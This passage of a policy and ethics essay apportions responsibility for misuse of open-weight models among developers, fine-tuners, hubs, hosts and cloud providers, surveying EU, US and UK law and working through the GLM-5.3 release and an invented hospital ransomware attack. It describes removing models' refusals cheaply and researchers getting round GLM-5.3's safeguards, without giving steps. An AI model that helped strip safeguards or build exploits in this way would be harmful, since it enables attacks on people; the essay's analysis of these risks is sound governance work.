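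For this purpose the host only needs to store the number of requests it blocked on each account, which reveals far less than the requests themselves. It might also keep the text of blocked requests for a few weeks so that customers could appeal mistakes. *Zero Retention* already lets the company keep operational data to prevent fraud, so storing the count would be a small addition.

Hosts need different rules for biology and cybersecurity. Very few customers have a good reason to ask how to make a virus more infectious, so a host can block such requests for nearly everyone. But security testers routinely ask for working attack code, and a classifier can't determine from the request whether they have permission to use it. The host should check the tester's employer and authorisation before allowing these requests.

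Neither measure works as well against fraud. A phishing email can look exactly like a real message from a bank, so a classifier that blocked all such emails would also block legitimate ones. A host would do better to look for suspicious patterns of use, such as a new account that writes 50,000 messages about blocked debit cards in one night.

Identity checks also put honest customers at risk, because a leaked list of people who use an uncensored model would embarrass many of them. A host could therefore let people use a small story-writing model anonymously and ask for identification only for models that could do serious damage.

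### Customers who could use their own machines

Hosts can object that strict rules would only push bad customers to run the models on their own computers, where nobody can watch them. This is the replaceability defence again, and its strength depends mainly on the size of the model.

Small uncensored models are easy to run at home. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the entries in its survey have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and ordinary graphics cards. If each weight is compressed to half a byte, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes. Venice's model has 24 billion weights and would take up about 12 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle. Refusing to run this model for a fraudster may therefore delay him by only an afternoon.

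The largest models are too big to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, the combined memory of 44 high-end 32-gigabyte gaming cards. Hadley calls this hardware requirement "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears as soon as someone offers the model as a service.

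A host that sells access to an uncensored copy of such a model therefore can't say that its customers would have managed without it. Most of them could not have run the model themselves, and the host removed that main obstacle. That defence is fair for a lightly supervised service that offers small models, but it weakens as models get larger, which is also when misuse is likely to be most dangerous. Hardware will get cheaper, and developers will fit more ability into smaller models, so a host should reconsider its rules every year or so.

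### Companies that only rent out computers

A criminal group with money can run the model on computers rented from a general cloud company instead of buying 44 graphics cards. Abliteration.ai or a similar service could do the same. The cloud company provides the machines but doesn't choose the model, and it may not know what its customer is running.

An infrastructure provider is like a landlord who rents out a workshop. The landlord shouldn't search it every week, and most tenants would rightly leave if he did. But he should know who his tenants are, and he must act if the police show him that one of them is making bombs. Hadley includes infrastructure providers among those with a duty, though he puts more emphasis on the companies that run the models.

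A cloud company therefore owes much less than a host. It should verify customers who rent enough computing power to run the largest models, forbid serious misuse in its contracts, and act quickly on credible reports. If a customer's hosting service keeps helping criminals after repeated warnings, the cloud company should stop renting to that customer. A cloud company that also offers ready-made access to models has a host's duties for that part of its business.

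## How laws divide duties along the chain

A cloud company that ignores repeated warnings about a criminal customer behaves badly whether or not a law forbids it. Laws are still useful for judging responsibility, because lawmakers have to decide in public who must do what. But lawmakers also respond to lobbying and to the cost of enforcement, so the lack of a legal duty doesn't show there is no moral one.

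### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads its model to someone else's hub, the provider is the developer, not the hub. Giving a model away counts as placing it on the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity, so the law probably doesn't reach many hobbyists.

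Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission thinks this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk (the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

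The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.8 × 10²³.

Undoing this model's safety training in 2023 cost less than $200. At $5 an hour, $200 pays for 40 hours on a specialist chip. If the chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10²⁰ in that time. The test requires about 1,900 times as many. The $5 method from 2024 would fall short by a factor of about 78,000 on a model this size.

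Even restoring dangerous knowledge would fall far short of the one-third threshold. A third of the training text for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models is about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as much as their simulated attacker used.

The test measures how much compute a modification used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. A company that trained Llama 2 on another 700 billion tokens of court judgments would become a provider, while someone who removed all its refusals in an afternoon would not. The Commission's underlying principle is a better guide, because removing a very capable model's refusals could significantly change its systemic risk. The Commission could in theory treat such a case differently, since its guidelines are not binding and it calls the one-third threshold only indicative.

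The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the high threshold as a way to spare most people who modify models. Sparing them the paperwork is reasonable, because a hobbyist can't document how Meta trained Llama 2. Even a modifier who meets the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. But the exemption also means that the AI Act's rules for model providers don't require an ordinary fine-tuner to retest a modified model, which is the most important duty when safeguards may have been lost.

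The Commission also thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change a model's systemic risk, so the modifier should take over the duty to assess it. By the same reasoning, the original developer remains responsible for preparing for small, predictable changes, and refusal removal is among the most predictable.

### What an open-source licence excuses

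A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid three of the AI Act's duties. It doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data.

These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 12 times the estimate for Llama 2, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. Providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download the weights. This is sensible, because publishing a model lets outsiders learn some of what the documents would have told them but does not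 make a dangerous model safer.

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must let people use, modify and redistribute the model without charge. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or requires large companies to seek separate permission. The developer may still verify users' identities, if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. A developer therefore can't defend an ungated release by arguing that any identity check would disqualify it.

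Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, though for open weights a recall could stop only the official downloads.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047 would have made the original developer's duty much more explicit. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

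Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner would have counted as a developer only after spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That amount of computation is 30% of the minimum for a covered model, close to the EU's one third. Below either threshold, the original developer's duty of care would have covered the modified copy, for example one that someone else had fine-tuned for $200.

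The bill required developers to take reasonable care against a few extreme kinds of harm. Its duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies that the developer controlled. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a legal version of the replaceability defence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that developers can't predict every use of their models, but the bill didn't require them to. The stronger objection was that developers, unsure how much care was enough, might stop publishing weights to be safe.

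Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be as dangerous as an expensive one, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. This is a good reason to doubt that cost measures danger, but developers may still have duties regarding predictable modifications.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power to check the identity of customers who could use it to train a covered model. This resembles a cloud company's moral duty to know its biggest customers, but a criminal needs much less computing power to run a modified model than to train one.

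California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and large developers must also publish a safety framework. A developer also has to publish a report before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of one of its own models. Someone who removes the refusals from another company's model is not a "frontier developer", because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care for derivatives. Its main principle is that a developer should explain how it manages catastrophic risks and not mislead the public about them.

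New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer had a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm.

These conditions are close to those for blame, and under them a criminal's free choice rightly does not always excuse everyone earlier in the chain. But the word "probable" is too lenient on developers because it leaves out unlikely catastrophes. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought the Act close to California's SB 53, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days. Neither law makes developers responsible for every copy that other people modify.

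### Tools made for abuse

Lawmakers have been much stricter with people who build a model for a harmful purpose. In the UK it was already illegal to make or share AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not to own or sell a model trained specifically to produce them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online, discovered a web page linking to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

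The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but the offence takes effect only on a date that ministers choose. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August, the Act's official text still marked the offence as not in force anywhere in the UK. In October, Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) described adapting a model to create such images as already illegal, but gave no start date.

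The government says in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. A fine-tuner who removes all of an image model's refusals for general use therefore probably commits no offence, even if he can foresee that somebody will use the model to make illegal images, because the law judges him mainly by his purpose. That is a reasonable limit on who should go to prison, but someone who was only careless can still be morally to blame.

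The Act also treats some ignorance as culpable. A person who supplies one of these tools has a defence if he can prove that he neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect it. A repackager who converts a model whose page advertises it for abuse has cause to suspect, even if he never read the page. A person who made or adapted the tool has no such defence, since he could hardly have done so for that purpose without knowing.

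Another part of the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these tools for testing. Before that, companies faced a serious risk of prosecution for checking whether their own models could produce abuse images. Nobody should blame a developer for skipping a test that the law prevented it from running, but the developer no longer has that excuse once it can get permission.

Lawmakers have extended the same approach to sexual images of adults. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's summary, describes a matching UK offence for tools made to create fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it. In the EU, a ban on "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked, began to apply on 2 December 2026. These rules are easier to justify than a ban on all uncensored models, because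 a tool built to make fake nude images of people without their consent has almost no legitimate use.

### Platforms that host other people's uploads

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users upload. It does not protect sites from federal criminal law or copyright claims. The principle is that the person who provides content is responsible for it. Supporters also fear that websites would delete a lot of harmless material if they could be sued over every upload.

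This protection suits a model hub better than a hosting provider, because a hosting provider helps produce each answer. American courts have not settled whether these answers count as information from someone else.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it loses that protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. It has no general duty to monitor what users upload. The UK's abuse-image offence similarly exempts a hub that stores one of these tools if the hub did not know what the tool was when a user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out.

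The Act is therefore more lenient with hubs than with repackagers, who must also show that they had no reason for suspicion. This is partly fair, because a repackager chooses which models to convert, or builds a system to do so, while a hub receives thousands of uploads it did not ask for. But a rule based only on actual knowledge gives a hub little reason to check its uploads. A hub that removes one tool and never checks the same account's other uploads may comply with the law while neglecting an easy precaution.

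These rules also depend on whether the model itself is illegal. A hub must act on a complaint about a model built to produce abuse images. Publishing an uncensored model is generally lawful, so a complaint that a model has lost its refusals usually doesn't oblige the hub to act. For most uncensored models, the hub therefore still decides what to do.

### Three ways to deal with people who modify models

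In their 2025 paper on regulating downstream developers, meaning anyone who modifies another organisation's model, Williams and colleagues compare three approaches.

Governments could directly regulate people who modify models, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous abilities or report incidents. This puts the duty on the person who created the additional risk and lets a regulator step in when the original developer's precautions fail. But modifiers are hard to regulate because they are numerous, varied and spread across the world, and many know too little about the original model to assess the danger. Strict rules could also deter useful work, such as adapting a model for hospitals.

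Those costs would be lower if the rules covered only a few people. The surveys by 10a Labs and Sokhansanj found that a handful of accounts supply much of what people download. A duty limited to widely used derivatives of very capable models could therefore exempt most accounts and still cover many of the downloads.

A second approach requires original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. They are fewer than modifiers and usually have more money and expertise. Regulators could also concentrate on the most powerful models. But original developers can't anticipate every change, and the regulator might have no power over a modifier who defeats their precautions. Developers might also become too restrictive. A company can block particular changes when it offers fine-tuning through its own service, but not once it publishes the weights, so a strict rule could push it to keep the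 model closed.

The third approach is to add no new regulation and instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing law on compensation applies to people who modify models. This is cheap and leaves most developers alone, but may not reduce the risk enough. Guidance could help a company that accidentally weakens the safeguards on its customer-service model, because the company would want to know about the problem. It would do very little to deter someone who removes refusals on purpose and already understands the result.

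Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate those who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for most fine-tuning, where the benefits are large and the harm is usually accidental. It is less convincing for deliberate refusal removal, because the people doing it already know they are removing safeguards.

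The law could base modifiers' duties on what they changed and how capable the model is, instead of how much computing the change took. Anyone who deliberately removed the refusals of a model with systemic risk would then have to test the result before publishing it. A regulator would struggle to enforce this against an anonymous uploader in another country, but a hub could ask for the test results before making the model public.

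## A worked case: GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026, passed through nearly every stage of the open-model supply chain within weeks. It is a general-purpose coding model with 753 billion weights and is also unusually good at breaking into computers.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the base model behind the earlier GLM-5.2 on longer and more varied tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws, but the model also became much better at building exploits, which are working attacks on those flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". However, this surprise came during training, and Z.ai had measured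 the ability before it published anything.

### From launch to modified copies

At first, people could use GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's own service. The company said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security assessments. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is built into the weights that people would download.

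Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Four weeks before the launch, NIST (2026), the US agency that includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had given the same warning about GLM-5.2's safeguards.

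Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was not a fully independent observer. Still, the delay was more than most developers had done.

It also had a gap, because while the main model's weights were still due, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files. The main model's weights followed under a more restrictive licence.

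Several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Abliteration.ai was selling access to one before the end of August. The original model's Hugging Face page recorded 410,074 downloads in a month. It listed 37 compressed versions and only 3 fine-tuned ones, but such lists can miss derivatives whose makers don't say which model they started from.

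### What the tests found

On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 may have been the best model available to a criminal who could not get vetted access.

Anthropic published its own results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's restricted model from April. Both models tried to build a complete exploit for the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

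GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's April model but not with its latest, Mythos 5, which fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own figures, which give credit for partial progress.

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how little human work an attack might need. A researcher gave the smaller Flash model public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's work and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, and cost $20.40.

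The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

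GLM-5.3's safeguards proved weak even in unmodified copies. Anthropic's researchers got around them easily, and the model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it was preparing to go public when it published these results. It gains if customers and governments distrust open models. But CAISI's findings on the model's abilities broadly match Anthropic's, and Z.ai had advertised many of the same abilities. The finding about safeguards relies more on Anthropic's own account, although Irregular's tests also support it.

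The cost of running the model is a better reason for doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates that running it takes eight specialist chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. It suggests that this expense may be the biggest obstacle for criminals. At that rate, a week's rent is about $5,000, which would deter a bored teenager but probably not a gang that expects a ransom of millions.

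Nobody has measured how much harm the release has done. In early autumn, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical security flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

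A wave of disclosed flaws may also mean that defenders are finding them first. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in November is more worrying, because it began in September, just after the release. But the officials did not single out GLM-5.3, and criminals could have used other models.

### Z.ai's case for publishing

Z.ai did not immediately respond when journalists asked about Irregular's findings. At the launch, it had argued that a world with "open attack surfaces" also needs "an open shield", meaning that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software should have tools as good as those Anthropic gives to selected organisations.

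The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, the free operating system that runs most internet servers. It offered to check selected free software projects for flaws and to give defenders access to the model. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and Anthropic's researchers reported the browser flaws they found with GLM-5.3 to the browser's maintainer.

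Most of these benefits did not require Z.ai to publish the weights. It could have checked free software and given defenders access through its own service, as it was already doing. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents shows why a defender might want an open model, but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which was already public and much worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

Still, some defenders need the weights, such as a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company. These defenders would have lost much less if Z.ai had waited a few more months to release GLM-5.3 than if it had kept the model closed for good.

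The wait would also have given people time to repair their software. If maintainers fixed 5% of the remaining flaws each week, about 90% of the flaws would still be open to attack after two weeks, and about 54% after twelve.

### A hypothetical attack on a hospital

The following attack is invented. A fine-tuner uses a free tool to remove GLM-5.3's refusals and uploads the result to a hub, where anyone can download it. He accurately describes it as uncensored and doesn't recommend it for any particular purpose. A repackager's automated system compresses the model and uploads the smaller copy to the same hub. Nobody complains about either version.

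A criminal gang downloads the compressed copy and runs it on its own machines. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a hospital's software and builds an exploit for it. The gang locks the hospital's records and demands £2 million. For three days the hospital has to turn ambulances away, and a patient dies on the longer journey to another hospital.

The gang could not have found the flaw without GLM-5.3, and no other open model could have replaced it. With more effort, the gang could probably have got the unmodified version to help. A hosting provider sells access to a different modified copy, which the gang never used.

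In the table, "benefit" covers both what each party gained and what good its conduct did for other people.

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Alternatives | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Essential: supplied the ability to attack | Knew the model's abilities and that people would remove its refusals | Complete before release, almost none after | Wait longer, or give access only to vetted defenders | Customers and reputation; real help to defenders |
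| Toolmaker | Remote: made removal easy | Knew that some criminals use such models | Chose what to release and which models to support | Decline to support the most dangerous models | Some help to researchers and novelists |
| Fine-tuner | Saved the gang time and money | Knew the refusals were gone | Complete before uploading | Gate the model or keep it private | Attention; some help to security testers |
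| Repackager | Made the model cheaper to run | Could have read the label | Chose what the system converts | Have a person check uncensored models | Convenience for users |
| Hub | Supplied the file | Could see the label and the download count | Could restrict or remove the model on its own site | Check the most capable uncensored models first | Visitors and general income |
| Host | None | None about this gang | None over this attack | None that would have mattered | None from this attack |
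| Attacker | Carried out the attack | Knew everything important, though not that this patient would die | Complete | Not attack | The ransom, if the hospital paid |

### The verdict under each principle

Buytaert would divide responsibility by control over each decision. A rival principle is to divide it by contribution and foresight. Floridi would, by default, hold every party that helped cause the harm fully responsible until that party gives a good reason why it shouldn't be.

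| Party | Control | Contribution and foresight | Floridi's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Responsible for publishing the weights | Considerable responsibility for the death | Full, unless the benefits justified publishing |
| Toolmaker | Responsible for releasing and updating the tool | Slight | Full at first, but he has a fairly good excuse |
| Fine-tuner | Responsible for uploading the model without a gate | Moderate | Full, with a weak excuse |
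| Repackager | Responsible for what the system converts | Slight to moderate | Full, unless checking was too much to expect |
| Hub | Responsible for how it checks uploads | Slight to moderate | Full, unless checking was too much to expect |
| Host | None | None | None |
| Attacker | Responsible for the attack | Greatest | Full, with no excuse |

The gang is guilty under every principle, and the host is cleared. Z.ai and the fine-tuner have to justify some of what they did under every principle.

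The principles give different answers about Z.ai's responsibility. If responsibility depends on control, the patient's family could ask Z.ai whether publishing the weights was a sound decision, but only the gang would be responsible for the death. If it depends on contribution and foresight, Z.ai is partly responsible for the death, because it supplied the ability to find the flaw and could expect criminals to use that ability.

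The second answer is more convincing in this case. If publishing the weights was wrong, it was wrong because of attacks like this one, so it would be strange to hold Z.ai responsible for the decision but not at all for the result. A defender of the control principle could rightly reply that the gang's success didn't make Z.ai any more careless. But the family has a claim to Z.ai's help only because the attack succeeded, and we can't explain that claim by judging the decision alone.

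Even so, Z.ai is to blame only if its reasons for publishing were not good enough. In its favour, it measured the danger, delayed the weights and was open about what it could not control. The two-week delay counts for much less if Z.ai spent it testing only the original model. Z.ai also released an ability that no other open model had, when it could have given defenders most of the benefit through its own service. On balance, Z.ai would deserve some blame for the hospital attack, mainly for publishing so soon. It would deserve much less than a developer that had never tested its model, and far less than the gang.

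The weakness of the original safeguards makes Z.ai more blameworthy and the fine-tuner slightly less so. The gang could probably have got around them without him, though he spared it some expense. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimated that removing refusals from the smaller Flash model cost about $4,400 in computing.

In practice, Floridi's default is harsher on the repackager and the hub, because they have to explain why nobody looked at the model and because outsiders can't easily find out how their automated systems work.

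The toolmaker's responsibility depends on when he last worked on the tool. If he released it before GLM-5.3 existed and it happened to work on that model, he never made a decision about GLM-5.3. If he read Anthropic's results in September and then updated the tool to support the model, he knew what he was helping people to unlock, and his responsibility would be closer to the fine-tuner's.

### If the copy was labelled for attacks

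Now suppose the fine-tuner had advertised his model for breaking into company networks. The file and the damage to the hospital would be the same, but he would have invited the gang to use the model. He would deserve nearly as much blame as the gang's members unless he had good reason to think only authorised testers would respond.

The repackager and the hub also look worse, because anyone who read the page would have had reason to suspect a crime. Such a model might also break Hugging Face's published rules if it were hosted there. The verdicts on Z.ai and the toolmaker hardly change, since Z.ai already had to expect that somebody would modify the model for attacks, and the toolmaker had no say in the label.

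The fine-tuner controlled the same things in both versions, so the control principle alone can't explain why his conduct is so much worse morally in this one. The contribution and foresight principles explain a little more, because the label made misuse more likely and easier to predict. But most of the difference lies in his purpose, which is not central to any of the three principles. Lepora and Goodin's checklist explains the difference better because it includes how far a helper shares the wrongdoer's aim.

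### If the hub had been warned

Suppose the label was again accurate and neutral, but a security researcher had written to the hub ten days before the gang downloaded the model. She sent links to both versions and evidence that they could build working exploits, and the hub did nothing.

The hub is now clearly at fault under all three principles. It knew about this model, could have restricted it in minutes, and can no longer use the excuse that it would have had to check millions of others. It might argue that the gang would have found a copy elsewhere. If so, its failure made less difference to the patient, but the hub was just as careless.

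The hub's responsibility for the patient's death depends heavily on when the researcher warned it. If she had written the day after the gang's download, removing the model could not have saved the patient, and her warning would not have made the hub any more responsible for the death. But it would be responsible for later attacks by people who downloaded the model while the hub was ignoring her warning.

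The other verdicts change only if the warning reached someone else. If the hub had forwarded it to the fine-tuner and he had left the model up, he would be in the same position as the hub.

### If the attacker used a paid host

The change with the largest effect would be if the gang had no suitable machines and paid a hosting provider that had removed GLM-5.3's refusals itself and kept no records of requests. The original fine-tuner, the repackager and the hub's modified copies would then have played no part in the attack. Under all three principles, the fine-tuner and the repackager would not be responsible for it, and neither would the hub for hosting those copies. The host would fill the fine-tuner's role as well as its own.

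The hosting company would probably be the most blameworthy party after the gang. It chose to remove the refusals, processed every request on its own machines, and charged for them. It also meant the gang didn't need eight specialist chips of its own. If the company could have screened requests for signs of an attack on a hospital and chose not to, its promise of privacy would be a poor excuse.

The verdict could be much milder for a host that had checked the customer's identity, seen a convincing but forged letter of permission from the hospital, and screened the requests. That host would have done most of what anyone could ask, though it would have contributed just as much to the death as the careless host. Under Floridi's default it would start with full responsibility, but it would have a very good defense.

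Z.ai's responsibility stays almost the same. It might have one more duty, because it could enforce a licence against a company with an address and a bank account. If the licence forbade such a service and Z.ai knew about this one, it should at least have objected.

### If another model was as good

The earlier changes barely affected Z.ai, because it decided before the others did. The next one affects Z.ai the most. Suppose that in July a rival had published a model just as good at attacking hospitals, and modified copies were already easy to get. The gang would have used one of those, and the patient would have died anyway.

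Z.ai's responsibility falls sharply when judged by contribution and foresight, provided it had checked the rival model before publishing. It is still responsible at first under Floridi's default, but now has a much better excuse. Its responsibility for the decision is unchanged when judged by control, although the decision was less dangerous and so easier to defend.

In August 2026, Z.ai could not truthfully have said this about exploits. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3, another leading open model, scored 32.2%. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of the 41 tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Kimi K3 in none.

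Z.ai would have a better argument if the gang had been able to build its own exploits and had needed a model only to find the flaw. On CyberGym, a test of that skill, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and the open model DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 83.3%, so Z.ai's release might have made little difference. Whether the defence succeeds can therefore depend on what the attacker needed the model to do, even when the model is the same.

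The fine-tuner could use a similar argument even in the original case, because several people published modified copies within days. It would help him if equally good copies were already available when he uploaded his, though it would not help whoever published the first one.

By 2028 there will probably be many open models as good as GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's release might contribute little to an attack that year. That would not change whether the company was right to publish the weights in August 2026, when no other open model was as good.
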